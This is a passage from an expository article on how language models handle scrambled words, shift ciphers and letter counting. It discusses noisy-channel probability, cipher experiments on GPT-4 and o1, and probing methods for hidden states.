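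The channel factor also depends on $c$, because some writers and kinds of text have more errors than others. Jurafsky and Martin cite error rates of 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text and 10–15% in web searches. In their example "two of thew", an assumed error rate of 5% makes "the" 35 times as likely to be the intended word as "thew", a rare word for muscular strength. If writers made mistakes in fewer than about one word in 670, "thew" would be more likely. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) builds this into a theory of conversation, in which both the channel and the prior depend on who is speaking. Similarly, a good predictor that has just passed three scrambled words should be more likely to treat "morf" as a fourth.

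### Acting as if the clean word were known

A model that predicts well after "acress" has to give "whose" nearly the same probability as after "actress", so it outwardly behaves as if it had worked out the clean word. Prediction versus representation is therefore partly a false choice, since inferring what the writer meant is one way to predict well. This is a small, precise case of Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding what produced the text, though here that is only a word and a typing error.

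However, the formula describes only the output probabilities, which many different calculations could produce. A huge table with an entry for every pair of $g$ and $c$ would give the same probabilities without containing a list of clean words. A sufficiently accurate network that went straight from the fragments and the context to the next token would also give them. The sum over $w$ is a convenient way to write the calculation, but a model need not compute it in that order, or at all.

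With human readers too, a Bayesian formula can predict behaviour without showing what mechanism produces it. Many people accept the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" until they try to say what it means. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) found that noisy-channel probabilities helped to predict how strongly sentences of this type fool readers, but it leaves open whether readers weigh several possible meanings at once.

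There is some evidence that next-token training can lead a model to hold such probabilities internally. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated training data with small random machines. Each machine has a few internal settings, and it prints a token every time it moves from one setting to another. The predictor receives only the tokens. To predict ideally, it needs a belief state $\eta$, which is a list of probabilities over the machine's settings, and it has to update that list after every token $x$:

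$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a machine in setting $i$ prints $x$ and moves to setting $j$. Multiplying by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ adds up the entries, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule again, with the machine's setting in place of the clean word.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on this data, then used linear regression to look for the ideal belief states in the models' internal vectors. For one machine with three settings, the belief states form a fractal when plotted, and a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64-dimensional vectors reproduced it. The pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input. In another machine, many different belief states predict the same next token and differ only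 in what they predict later. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal vectors matched distances between the ideal belief states ($R^2=0.95$) far better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2=0.31$).

These are toy models, and the regression doesn't test whether the model uses the information it finds. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), describes the earlier work as showing that transformers trained this way *must* represent the probabilities of the whole future. The experiments don't show that they must. A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens again at every position, so it could work out what it needs to know about "acress" later instead of storing a conclusion when it first reads the word.

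### Garbled text is often followed by more garbled text

The first factor in the sum, $p(\text{next}\mid w,g,c)$, still contains $g$ after the clean word is fixed, because the garbling is also evidence about what comes next. One could drop $g$ if garbling were pure accident, but someone who has scrambled two words will probably scramble the third.

As another example with invented numbers, suppose that in one text out of a hundred, the writer scrambles every word of four letters or more. In the other 99, the writer scrambles one such word in a hundred. If the first such word in a text is scrambled, the chance that the writer scrambles them all is about 50%. If the second is scrambled too, the chance is 99%. A predictor that has read "Waht is the cpaital" should therefore expect "of Frnace" rather than "of France".

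The same reasoning applies to the answer. A pure predictor should favor something like "Prais" if the person who wrote the question also writes the answer, and "Paris" if somebody else replies, as on a web forum. A clean answer is the better prediction only when the context indicates a change of writer. This fits the earlier result from Zheng and colleagues that fluent replies depended on instruction tuning that marked the reply as a separate turn. Whether a model answers a garbled question cleanly may therefore depend as much on context and post-training as on how well it read the question.

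Whether the output is clean also depends on how a program picks tokens from the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives each word a 15% chance of being garbled. The clean word is still the most probable continuation, so a program that always picks the top token will write clean text, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will garble about 15% of the words. This may be why temperature mattered so much in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with damaged strings.

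Models don't always make errors as often as people do. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found far fewer typos in text written by GPT-2, a base model, than in human text. Of the 754 typos it counted in GPT-2's output, 706 involved spacing or punctuation and only 48 were misspelled words. The paper suggests that people make more typos because they type letter by letter, while GPT-2 writes in larger chunks. A sampling method that excludes improbable tokens would also reduce typos.

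A similar experiment with arithmetic, *Early Results: Do LLMs complete false equations with false equations?*, put up to 1,024 false sums in front of an unfinished one. The model's error rate never exceeded 38%. An ideal predictor should give a false answer a very high probability, but that probability is spread over many possible numbers, so the right answer may remain the most probable single choice. A model can therefore take account of the errors in its prompt and still give the right answer.

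If the garbling helps predict what comes next, a good predictor should also keep track of it. That may be why Jain and colleagues found that typos still affected the hidden states at the end of pretraining, although a model that only partly works out the intended words would show the same effect.

### How hard is the inference?

In English, a word's letters usually identify it, whatever their order. Sperduti and Moreo measured this in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* using the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words. Splitting it at the spaces gave them 1,094,782 different word forms. They then put the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order, so that "form" and "from" both became "form". Only 1,372 word forms became identical to another. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, 13,904 did.

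Those are 0.13% and 1.27% of the vocabulary, but collisions are more common in running text, because many forms in the vocabulary occur only once or twice, while the colliding words include "from", "with", "there" and "who". The 13,904 words occur 2,567 times each on average, which adds up to about 36 million words, or more than a third of the corpus. With only the inner letters sorted, the share is about 2.5%. Many of these collisions are harmless, though, because the other word is rarely used, such as "whit" for "with".

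Sperduti and Moreo next tested whether context can separate the colliding words. They blanked out each one in turn and checked whether BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanked-out words using the text on both sides, scored the original higher than the words it collides with. It did so in 96.58% of cases with the inner letters unordered and 97.01% with all letters unordered. Since colliding words have the same sorted letters, the channel factor can't separate them, so the test measures how well the prior does alone.

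BERT usually did very well, but the paper doesn't compare its percentages with those of a program that always picks the more common word. If "from" were ten times as common as "form", such a program would be right 91% of the time without looking at the context. BERT did much worse on some pairs in which neither word is so much more common, getting 39% for "spectre" and "sceptre" and 65% for "presume" and "supreme". Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as preferring "three" to "there" in "could you give me your number there?"

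The context in this test was also clean. In a fully scrambled text, the surrounding words are scrambled too, and a model that reads from left to right has only the preceding words when it first reaches the gap. The test shows that English sentences contain enough information to distinguish most colliding words, but not how well BERT would extract that information from scrambled sentences, which Sperduti and Moreo say they didn't intend to test.

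They also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia: one on clean text, one on text with the inner letters of longer words sorted, and one on text with all their letters sorted. They then fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests.

| Training text | Average GLUE score, 500,000 steps | Average GLUE score, 2 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
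| Clean | 0.712 | Not reported |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

Losing the letter order lowered scores only slightly, and with four times as much training, the model trained on words with sorted inner letters nearly matched the model trained on clean text. The exception was judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where the clean model scored 0.195 and the other two scored 0.106 and 0.072. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting whole words destroys information that longer training can't recover. But their conclusion rests on small differences, and after 500,000 steps the model trained on fully sorted words scored higher than the one trained on words with sorted inner letters, even though full sorting destroys more information.

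These models were trained on sorted text, in which every "person" becomes "peorsn". Each word has one fixed new spelling, and the researchers built new tokenizers for those spellings. Learning such text is like learning a language in which a few words happen to look alike. It differs from learning to read scrambled text in the usual sense because the model gets no practice at connecting different scrambled versions of the same word. A chatbot has to do this when it receives "dtcoor" in one message and "dcootr" in the next, both meaning "doctor".

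### A two-megabyte network that reads scrambled words

Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016), in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, built a small network to recover clean words from garbled ones. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between. It then chooses one of 10,000 words as the correct one. They trained it on about 40,000 sentences.

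The network corrected 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters, excluding words of up to three letters and words with numbers, which were left unjumbled. A standard spelling checker corrected 57%. A version of the network with 50 units in its main layer instead of 650 took up about two megabytes and still corrected 98.48%. The network also hardly needed context. When it was trained without regard to earlier words, it corrected 98.69%, which was not significantly different. Apart from errors in capital letters, most of its remaining mistakes were confusions between words like "form" and "from".

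Much of this success comes from the input format. "Dtcoor" and "dcootr" have the same first letter, last letter and letters between, so the network receives identical input for both and never has to learn that the order doesn't matter. A character-based network that receives the letters in order, trained on the same text, corrected only 17% of the jumbled words. Deleted letters were harder for the small network (85.74%) because they change the letter counts. "Place" without its "l" is "pace", and "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

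A language model gets none of this help, because it receives tokens rather than letters. Reading scrambled text is therefore harder for GPT-4 than for Sakaguchi and colleagues' network, but the extra difficulty lies in recovering the letters from the tokens. Once a system has the letters, it may need only a few dozen units and a word list to identify the word.

### People pay a cost too

People often compare models' ability to read garbled text with the internet meme claiming that readers can cope with any order of letters as long as the first and last stay in place. Rayner, White and colleagues tested a mild version of this claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (2006). Thirty students read eighty sentences with letters swapped in about 40% of the words. The altered words were all content words of at least five letters.

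| Letters swapped | Words per minute | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 255 | |
| In the middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few of the words. Replacing letters slowed reading much more than moving them did. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading took three times as long with wrong letters in the middle of words ("prkylem" for "problem") and four times as long with wrong letters at the beginning. They conclude that readers depend on a word's letters and can't rely on context alone.

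The meme uses fairly gentle scrambles. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge points out that "Cragdimbe Utinsivery" follows the same rule as the meme's "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" but is much harder to read. A reader who used only the end letters and an unordered set of inner letters would find both equally easy. People must therefore also use the approximate positions of the letters, which makes sense if most of the errors they meet are small slips.

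The first letter matters in very different systems. Sakaguchi and colleagues trained versions of their network that ignored the order of more letters. Accuracy fell to 98.68% when the network also ignored the position of the last letter, to 98.12% when it ignored that of the first letter instead, and to 96.79% when it ignored both. They suggest that the network reproduces at least part of how people recognize words. The Tokyo team's models, described earlier, also generally did better when the first letter stayed in place. But if the first letter of an English word narrows down the candidates more than the last, any system that uses letters efficiently will show this pattern, so the resemblance is weak evidence that language models read as people do.

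Two of the factors in the formula, $p(w\mid c)$ and $p(\text{next}\mid w,g,c)$, depend on knowledge of which words go together and what tends to follow them, which a model also needs for clean text. Garbled text also requires $p(g\mid w,c)$, which depends on knowledge of how words get damaged, and a two-megabyte network can have much of that knowledge. If a chatbot gives sensible advice after reading "dtcoor", the advice may be evidence that it understands something about doctors, but it would be equally good evidence if the user had typed "doctor".

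## Do the failures follow what next-token prediction would lead us to expect?

Real models fall short of an ideal predictor, and if next-token training shapes how they work, their mistakes should reflect it. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out which problems should be hard for a system trained to predict internet text, then gave those problems to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They borrow the reasoning from biology. A bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later should have a good memory for places, and one such species does remember places better than a related bird that depends less on buried food.

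*Embers of Autoregression* predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text. It predicted that a probable input would help too, but less than a probable answer. Most of the tasks have a single right answer that a simple procedure would always find, so probability would make no difference to a system that followed the procedure.

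McCoy and colleagues predict only that some problems will be harder than others, not that models can't solve the hard ones. They also mostly used plain prompts that don't bring out a model's best performance. Higher scores from a newer model therefore don't refute the prediction unless the difference between likely and unlikely cases also disappears.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places, is popular on web forums for hiding spoilers. Rot-1 and rot-3 often appear in texts that explain ciphers. The other 22 shifts are rare. McCoy and colleagues estimate that rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2 in internet text. Anyone who can decode one shift can decode them all, so researchers can vary how common the task is while keeping its difficulty roughly constant.

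The researchers told the models which shift they had used, showed them one example, and asked them to decode 100 sentences from a news site. GPT-4 got 82% right with rot-1, 76% with rot-3 and about half with rot-13. It got less than 3% right with every other shift, including 2% with rot-2. GPT-3.5 could decode only rot-13, and only 21% of the time. It is odd that GPT-4 did worse with rot-13 than with rot-1 or rot-3, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of forums and explanatory texts.

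Replacing words in the news sentences with unlikely ones made the answers less probable, and shuffling the words made them even less so. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51% for the original sentences to 13% for the shuffled ones.

Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 twice returns it to where it started. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21% correctly. The main difference is whether the gibberish is in the input or the output, which supports the prediction that improbable output reduces accuracy more than improbable input does.

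### How "owl" becomes "own"

In another test, the researchers changed one word of a likely sentence to a similar but implausible word. One sentence included the phrase "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". It also decoded "chanted" as "changed" and "otters" as "others". Both models gave the likely sentence more often than the correct one.

Bayes' rule can explain this. In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose a model misjudges each letter with probability $e$, and is equally likely to pick any of the 25 wrong letters. The first two letters fit both words equally well, so only the third affects the odds:

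$$\frac{p(\text{own}\mid\text{bjy},c)}{p(\text{owl}\mid\text{bjy},c)}=\frac{p(\text{own}\mid c)}{p(\text{owl}\mid c)}\times\frac{e/25}{1-e}.$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the sentence. If "own" is 50,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their" (an invented figure), the results are as follows:

| Chance of misjudging a letter | Probability of "own" | Probability of "owl" |
| --- | --- | --- |
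| 1% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 17% | 83% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

A model that decodes 999 letters in 1,000 correctly would still write "own". With a cipher the model barely knows, the letters carry almost no information, so its output depends almost entirely on its prior about which text is likely. This fits GPT-4's answers in rot-10, some of which were famous quotations. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

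In the last row of the table, an ideal predictor that knew the cipher would make no mistakes with letters and write "owl". These errors therefore come from next-token training combined with an imperfectly learned cipher, and we should expect them to become rarer as models learn the cipher better.

The same tendency to favor likely words usually helps with garbled text, because the likelier word is usually the one the writer meant. But it may also inflate test scores. GPT-4 restored scrambled news sentences almost perfectly, but news sentences are fairly predictable. A less predictable scrambled sentence, such as one about a bridge and an owl, would be a harder test of whether the model uses the letters.

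### What written reasoning changes

Writing out the steps should make guessing less necessary. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode single seven-letter words. The words ranged from common ones like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw", and all had exactly two tokens. GPT-4 scored zero with most shifts when it answered without written steps, but averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic can't have been the obstacle.

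Accuracy with rot-13 was 70% for the most probable words and 26% for the least probable. The published counts also show where the difference arose. Each row of this table covers 100 words:

| Cipher and type of word | Every letter right in the steps | Of these, final answer wrong | Some letter wrong in the steps | Of these, final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rot-4, probable | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 |
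| Rot-4, improbable | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 |
| Rot-13, probable | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 |

GPT-4 decoded all the letters correctly about as often for nonsense words as for common ones. Most of the difference in its final answers arose when it put the letters together. When it got letters wrong in rot-4, it still arrived at the right word 34 times out of 74 for common words, but only once out of 79 for nonsense words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that with rot-13, the model may also go straight from the coded word to a memorized answer. That is less likely with rot-4, a rare cipher. The corrected rot-4 answers look more like reading garbled text, because GPT-4 misspelled a word and then read its own misspelling correctly.

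However, these counts may be unreliable. The paper states that final answers were generally less accurate than the letters strung together, but this is true of only one of the four rows.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example of the opposite error, in which a correct spelling leads to a wrong word. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". The model's written steps were correct, but its final answer was "ranker zlmqwe". It replaced the first nonsense word with an English word that also starts with "ra".

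### Has the effect gone away?

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was an early model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on o1. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4. So o1 was much more accurate throughout, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers was no smaller.

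How common a task is affected o1 less than older models. The older models had done far better on common versions of some tasks than on rare ones, while o1 did about equally well on both. The difference returned when the tasks were harder. O1 decoded probable sentences about as well in the rare rot-12 as in rot-13, but did worse in rot-12 when the sentences were less probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher, even where its accuracy was almost the same, so part of the effect now appeared as extra reasoning rather than lower accuracy.

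McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for o1's remaining bias toward probable answers. The model still generates text, and that process favours probable text. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and choose one that ends in a plausible answer. Either could happen even though reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers.

Later tests are consistent with this pattern but don't measure the effect directly. In the 2025 benchmark with the "ranker" error, GPT-4o got at most 36% of natural-language items exactly right with a shift of 12, and Llama 3.1 8B got none. *CipherBank* (2025) found that models made many errors in names when decoding two more complicated ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so we would expect a model that relies on probability to fail on them. It is hard to find a published repeat of the likely-versus-unlikely comparison on models from 2026, so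 it is unclear whether the gap persists in current models or appears only on harder ciphers.

### An unusual cipher that models read well

One informal result doesn't fit the frequency account well. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), a post on a personal website, tested whether models could decode a cipher that adds a fixed offset to the Unicode number of every character, including spaces. The author tried six messages at each offset, without revealing the offset to the models, and told them to reply with only the decoded message.

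Claude 3.7 Sonnet could work out and undo small offsets, but its success rate fell as the offset moved away from zero. Yet decoding was nearly perfect at an offset of 118,784, which turns ordinary letters into characters from Unicode's block for Byzantine musical notation. The author found that this encoding worked across several model families, and more consistently than an ordinary Caesar cipher (a shift cipher), which should be far more common in training text.

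Tokenization may explain this. OpenAI's o200k tokenizer splits each of these characters into several tokens. For every lowercase letter except "m", the first two tokens are the same and only the third identifies the letter. Zhuo and colleagues had similarly found that a model performs much better with one repeated invisible character than with many different ones.

The number 118,784 is also special in UTF-8 because it is a multiple of 64. UTF-8 stores the last six binary digits of a shifted character's number in the character's final byte, and adding a multiple of 64 leaves those digits unchanged. The final byte is therefore 64 higher than the ordinary letter's byte: 161 for "a" instead of 97, and 186 for "z" instead of 122. A model that has learned how bytes relate to letters could use this regularity, but it must have learned that relationship from text, and the author can't think of any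 text that would teach it.

Six messages per offset are too few for fine comparisons, and the author presents the token explanation as a vague hint. If the result holds up, though, we can't predict how hard a cipher will be from how often people use it alone. McCoy and colleagues can accommodate this, because their method also considers a model's architecture and training data. The result would count more heavily against the view that models decode only ciphers they have seen many times.

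### Good spelling, bad counting

Models that can read scrambled words have been notoriously bad at counting letters, such as the "r"s in "strawberry". This isn't mainly because they can't spell the words. GPT-3 correctly spelled about 85% of the tokens tested in *The “spelling miracle”*, an online post, and many of its mistakes sounded right, such as "Nickson" for "Nixon". In McCoy and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words.

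Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, found that Gemma 2 9B, a small model, spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words correctly. But when asked whether a word contained a certain letter, it often said yes when the letter wasn't there. For the worst letter, it gave about 10.5 false reports for every correct one.

That ratio may make the model look worse than it is. Suppose a letter occurs in 1% of words, and a model reports it in all of those words but also in 10% of the others. It would make about ten false reports for every correct one, yet answer about 90% of the questions correctly. Still, a model that used its knowledge of spelling would hardly ever report a letter that isn't there. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B went through the letters of "hello", found no "a", and then concluded that the word contained one.

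Counting letters is harder still for small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly answered "1". A model that relied on probable answers would do this, because a letter that appears in an English word usually appears only once. McCoy and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-4 with long lists of letters. It correctly counted 30 letters in one list but also answered "30" for a list of 29, and its accuracy correlated more closely with how common a number is in web text than with how large it is.

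*CharBench* (2025) reports that models had more trouble finding the first or last position of a letter than counting how often it occurs. Average accuracy across its models and tasks was 50.33%.

By late 2025, the leading chatbots could correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* shows that small changes to the question still caused errors. Gemini got it wrong when the question included an extra "r" in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. The paper also gives examples that suggest developers trained recent models on the original question. The failures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

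*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. On four tasks, including finding a letter in a string and giving the string's length, models with at least 27 billion parameters usually scored 90% or more after seeing four examples. On a much harder task, copying the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time. Many mid-sized models can therefore check for a letter fairly reliably but still usually fail to keep track of positions over thousands of characters. These scores don't cover the largest commercial models, which may do better.

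### Does bad counting mean a weak representation of words?

To read "dtcoor" as "doctor", a model has to get from letters to a word, but to count the letters in "strawberry", it has to go the other way, from the word to its letters, and then add them up. Sakaguchi and colleagues' two-megabyte network recovered words from scrambled letters almost perfectly and had no means of getting from a word back to its letters. A language model could likewise represent "strawberry" robustly as a word but have poor access to its letters.

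Tokenization adds to the difficulty, because a clean word is often a single token whose spelling the model must have learned. Xiong and colleagues found that putting spaces between the letters of a word helped models edit it. When Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same length, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. The random strings had about 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for the English words. If familiarity mattered most, the English words should have been easier.

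*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about where models keep information about letters. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 16 open models. When a word appeared in a sentence that contained no question about it, the classifiers could predict its first, last and most frequent letters from the hidden states at that word, better than from basic facts such as its length. For the last letter, about 70% of this advantage was already in the token embedding.

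Next, they asked the model about the word and examined the position where the answer would begin. Information about the letters increased there in the later layers, and it increased more in larger models. The classifier did worse at the answer position than at the word in Qwen3-0.6B, but better in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. For the word's length, the classifiers found almost no usable information at the word beyond what basic facts about the letters gave, but a good deal at the answer position.

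*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* similarly found that when models had to spell out a token, information about its characters increased sharply in the later layers. So models seem to store some facts about letters with the word and work out or reorganize others when a task requires them. Acharya and colleagues note that their classifiers don't show what causes a model's answer, and the extra information could have been present earlier in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

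Failing to count letters is therefore weak evidence against a shared representation of clean and garbled words. A shared representation requires "dtcoor" to lead to what the model knows about "doctor", but the six letters needn't be easy to access from there. The failures do count against the stronger claim that a model has one complete entry for each word, with its meaning and spelling equally available to every task. Gemma 2 could spell words but still made false claims about their letters, so its knowledge of spelling didn't carry over reliably from one question to another.

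### What the probability effects prove

The cipher results are good evidence that next-token training affects behaviour on tasks that have little to do with predicting ordinary text. They don't show that models work like autocomplete. McCoy and colleagues say they aren't claiming that a model calculates a prior and a channel probability. They describe the problem a model has to solve and leave open how it solves it.

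All three explanations of how models read garbled text can account for a model writing "own" in place of "owl". The recall explanation is that the model has seen the coded form of "own" far more often than that of "owl". The surface-statistics explanation is that "a bridge of their" and a couple of familiar letters make "own" the likely output. The shared-representation explanation is that the coded letters lead to internal representations of both words, and the context makes "own" more likely. So a preference for likely words is not evidence that a model lacks word representations.

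In Prabhakar and colleagues' experiment, setting aside any advantage for common ciphers, accuracy generally fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. Shifting back 25 places is the same as shifting forward one, so the recovery suggests that GPT-4 often moved in whichever direction was shorter. It also sometimes moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction. The frequency of ciphers in training text doesn't explain the recovery, because large shifts such as rot-25 are rare. A process that moves along the alphabet and makes more errors on longer moves would explain it, and next-token training could have produced that process too.

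## Which tests can tell a shared word representation from surface statistics?

To distinguish between recall, surface statistics and a shared representation, researchers can control what the model reads, measure its hidden states, or change those states and see whether the answer changes. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order, and the experiments get harder to run.

### Behavioural controls

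A model can't have memorized fresh texts, such as the Tokyo team's news stories, but it may have seen their garbled words, such as "dtcoor", in much older text. Invented words avoid this problem. An experimenter could tell a model that a belvanter is a spoon for measuring salt, then ask what a bvnelater is for. The model is very unlikely to have seen "bvnelater" in training. But a right answer wouldn't establish a shared representation, because the model may only have matched the letters of two strings in the prompt.

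The team's random-letter control also works for single words. If a model continues "The dtcoor prescribed" just as sensibly when random letters replace "dtcoor", the sensible continuation came from the context. In a sentence such as "The next word on the list is dtcoor", the other words give no clue that the word is "doctor".

An experimenter can separate the effect of a typo's spelling from the effect of its tokens by feeding a model the single token "doctor", the same word split into d/o/c/t/o/r, and the typo split into d/o/c/t/r/o. If accuracy over many such words is 95%, 90% and 70% respectively, the change in tokens lowers accuracy by five points and the misspelling lowers it by another twenty.

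Surface statistics are harder to rule out from a model's outputs alone. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a demanding test that could be adapted for this. They fine-tune a model on a few inputs with arbitrary labels, then check how it labels others. If the model has learned the right underlying states, it should give the same label to two inputs that stand for the same state, and often give different labels to inputs that stand for different states. The second condition is needed because a model that gave every input the same label would meet the first.

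Similar tests have used planetary orbits, positions on a line and board games. To run one with words, one could assign 0 or 1 at random to a few hundred clean words, fine-tune a model on those labels, and test it on scrambled versions of the words. If "doctor" was assigned 1, a model with a shared representation should also answer 1 for "dtcoor". A model relying on surface statistics should have to guess, because nothing in its training text connects the fragments of "dtcoor" with that label. The prompt wouldn't contain the clean word, so the model couldn't find the answer by matching letters.

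Correct answers alone are weak evidence of how a model got them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested language models on logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored only 0.21 and 0.56 on two measures of coherence, where a true world model would score 1.

### Similarity of hidden states

The usual measure of how alike two hidden states $u$ and $v$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

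$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a model's states for "doctor" and "doctro" have a similarity of 0.6. Whether that is high depends on the scores for unrelated words.

In model A, every hidden state is the sum of a vector $c$, which is the same for all words, and a part specific to the word. The specific parts have length 1 and, for unrelated words, are perpendicular to each other and to $c$. If $c\cdot c=1.5$, any two unrelated words score

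$$\frac{c\cdot c}{c\cdot c+1}=\frac{1.5}{2.5}=0.6.$$

Suppose two models both give "doctor" and "doctro" a similarity score of 0.6. In Model A, all word vectors share a common vector, and "window" also scores about 0.6 with "doctor", so "doctro" is no closer to "doctor" than "window" is. Model B has no common vector and unrelated words score about 0, so a score of 0.6 means that the specific parts for "doctor" and "doctro" have a lot in common.

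Real models can resemble model A. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) therefore estimates a baseline from 1,000 randomly sampled words and subtracts it from the raw score. *IsoScore* (2021) cites the claim that this baseline approaches 1 in some cases, and notes that the baseline depends heavily on the mean of the vectors. In model A, subtracting $c$ from every state would lower the baseline from 0.6 to 0. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens, so a high score may reflect only a handful of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state.

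The score also depends on how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. A typo in a common word might therefore score lower than one in a rare word, even if the model reads both equally well. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine is reliable for a particular text encoder.

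Random words are also too easy a comparison for garbled text. Two states from the same sentence will partly match because they share a context, and "doctro" shares five letters with "doctrine". A fairer test would replace "doctor" in the sentence with "window" and then "doctrine", and compare all three words' states with the state for "doctro". If "doctor" matched "doctro" much more closely than the other two did, that would be evidence against an explanation based only on surface statistics, but it wouldn't show that later layers use what the states have in common.

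### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe calculates

$$p(\text{label}\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b),$$

where training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the property.

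Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe's own learning. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label words with parts of speech such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

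| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but became far better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can more easily identify each word from the first layer and look up its usual part of speech.

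*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a fixed random label, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random labels even though its other tests suggested that the prompts learned little on their own. It questions the assumption that success on a random task can only come from the probe. A hidden state that clearly identifies a word makes that word's label easier to memorize.

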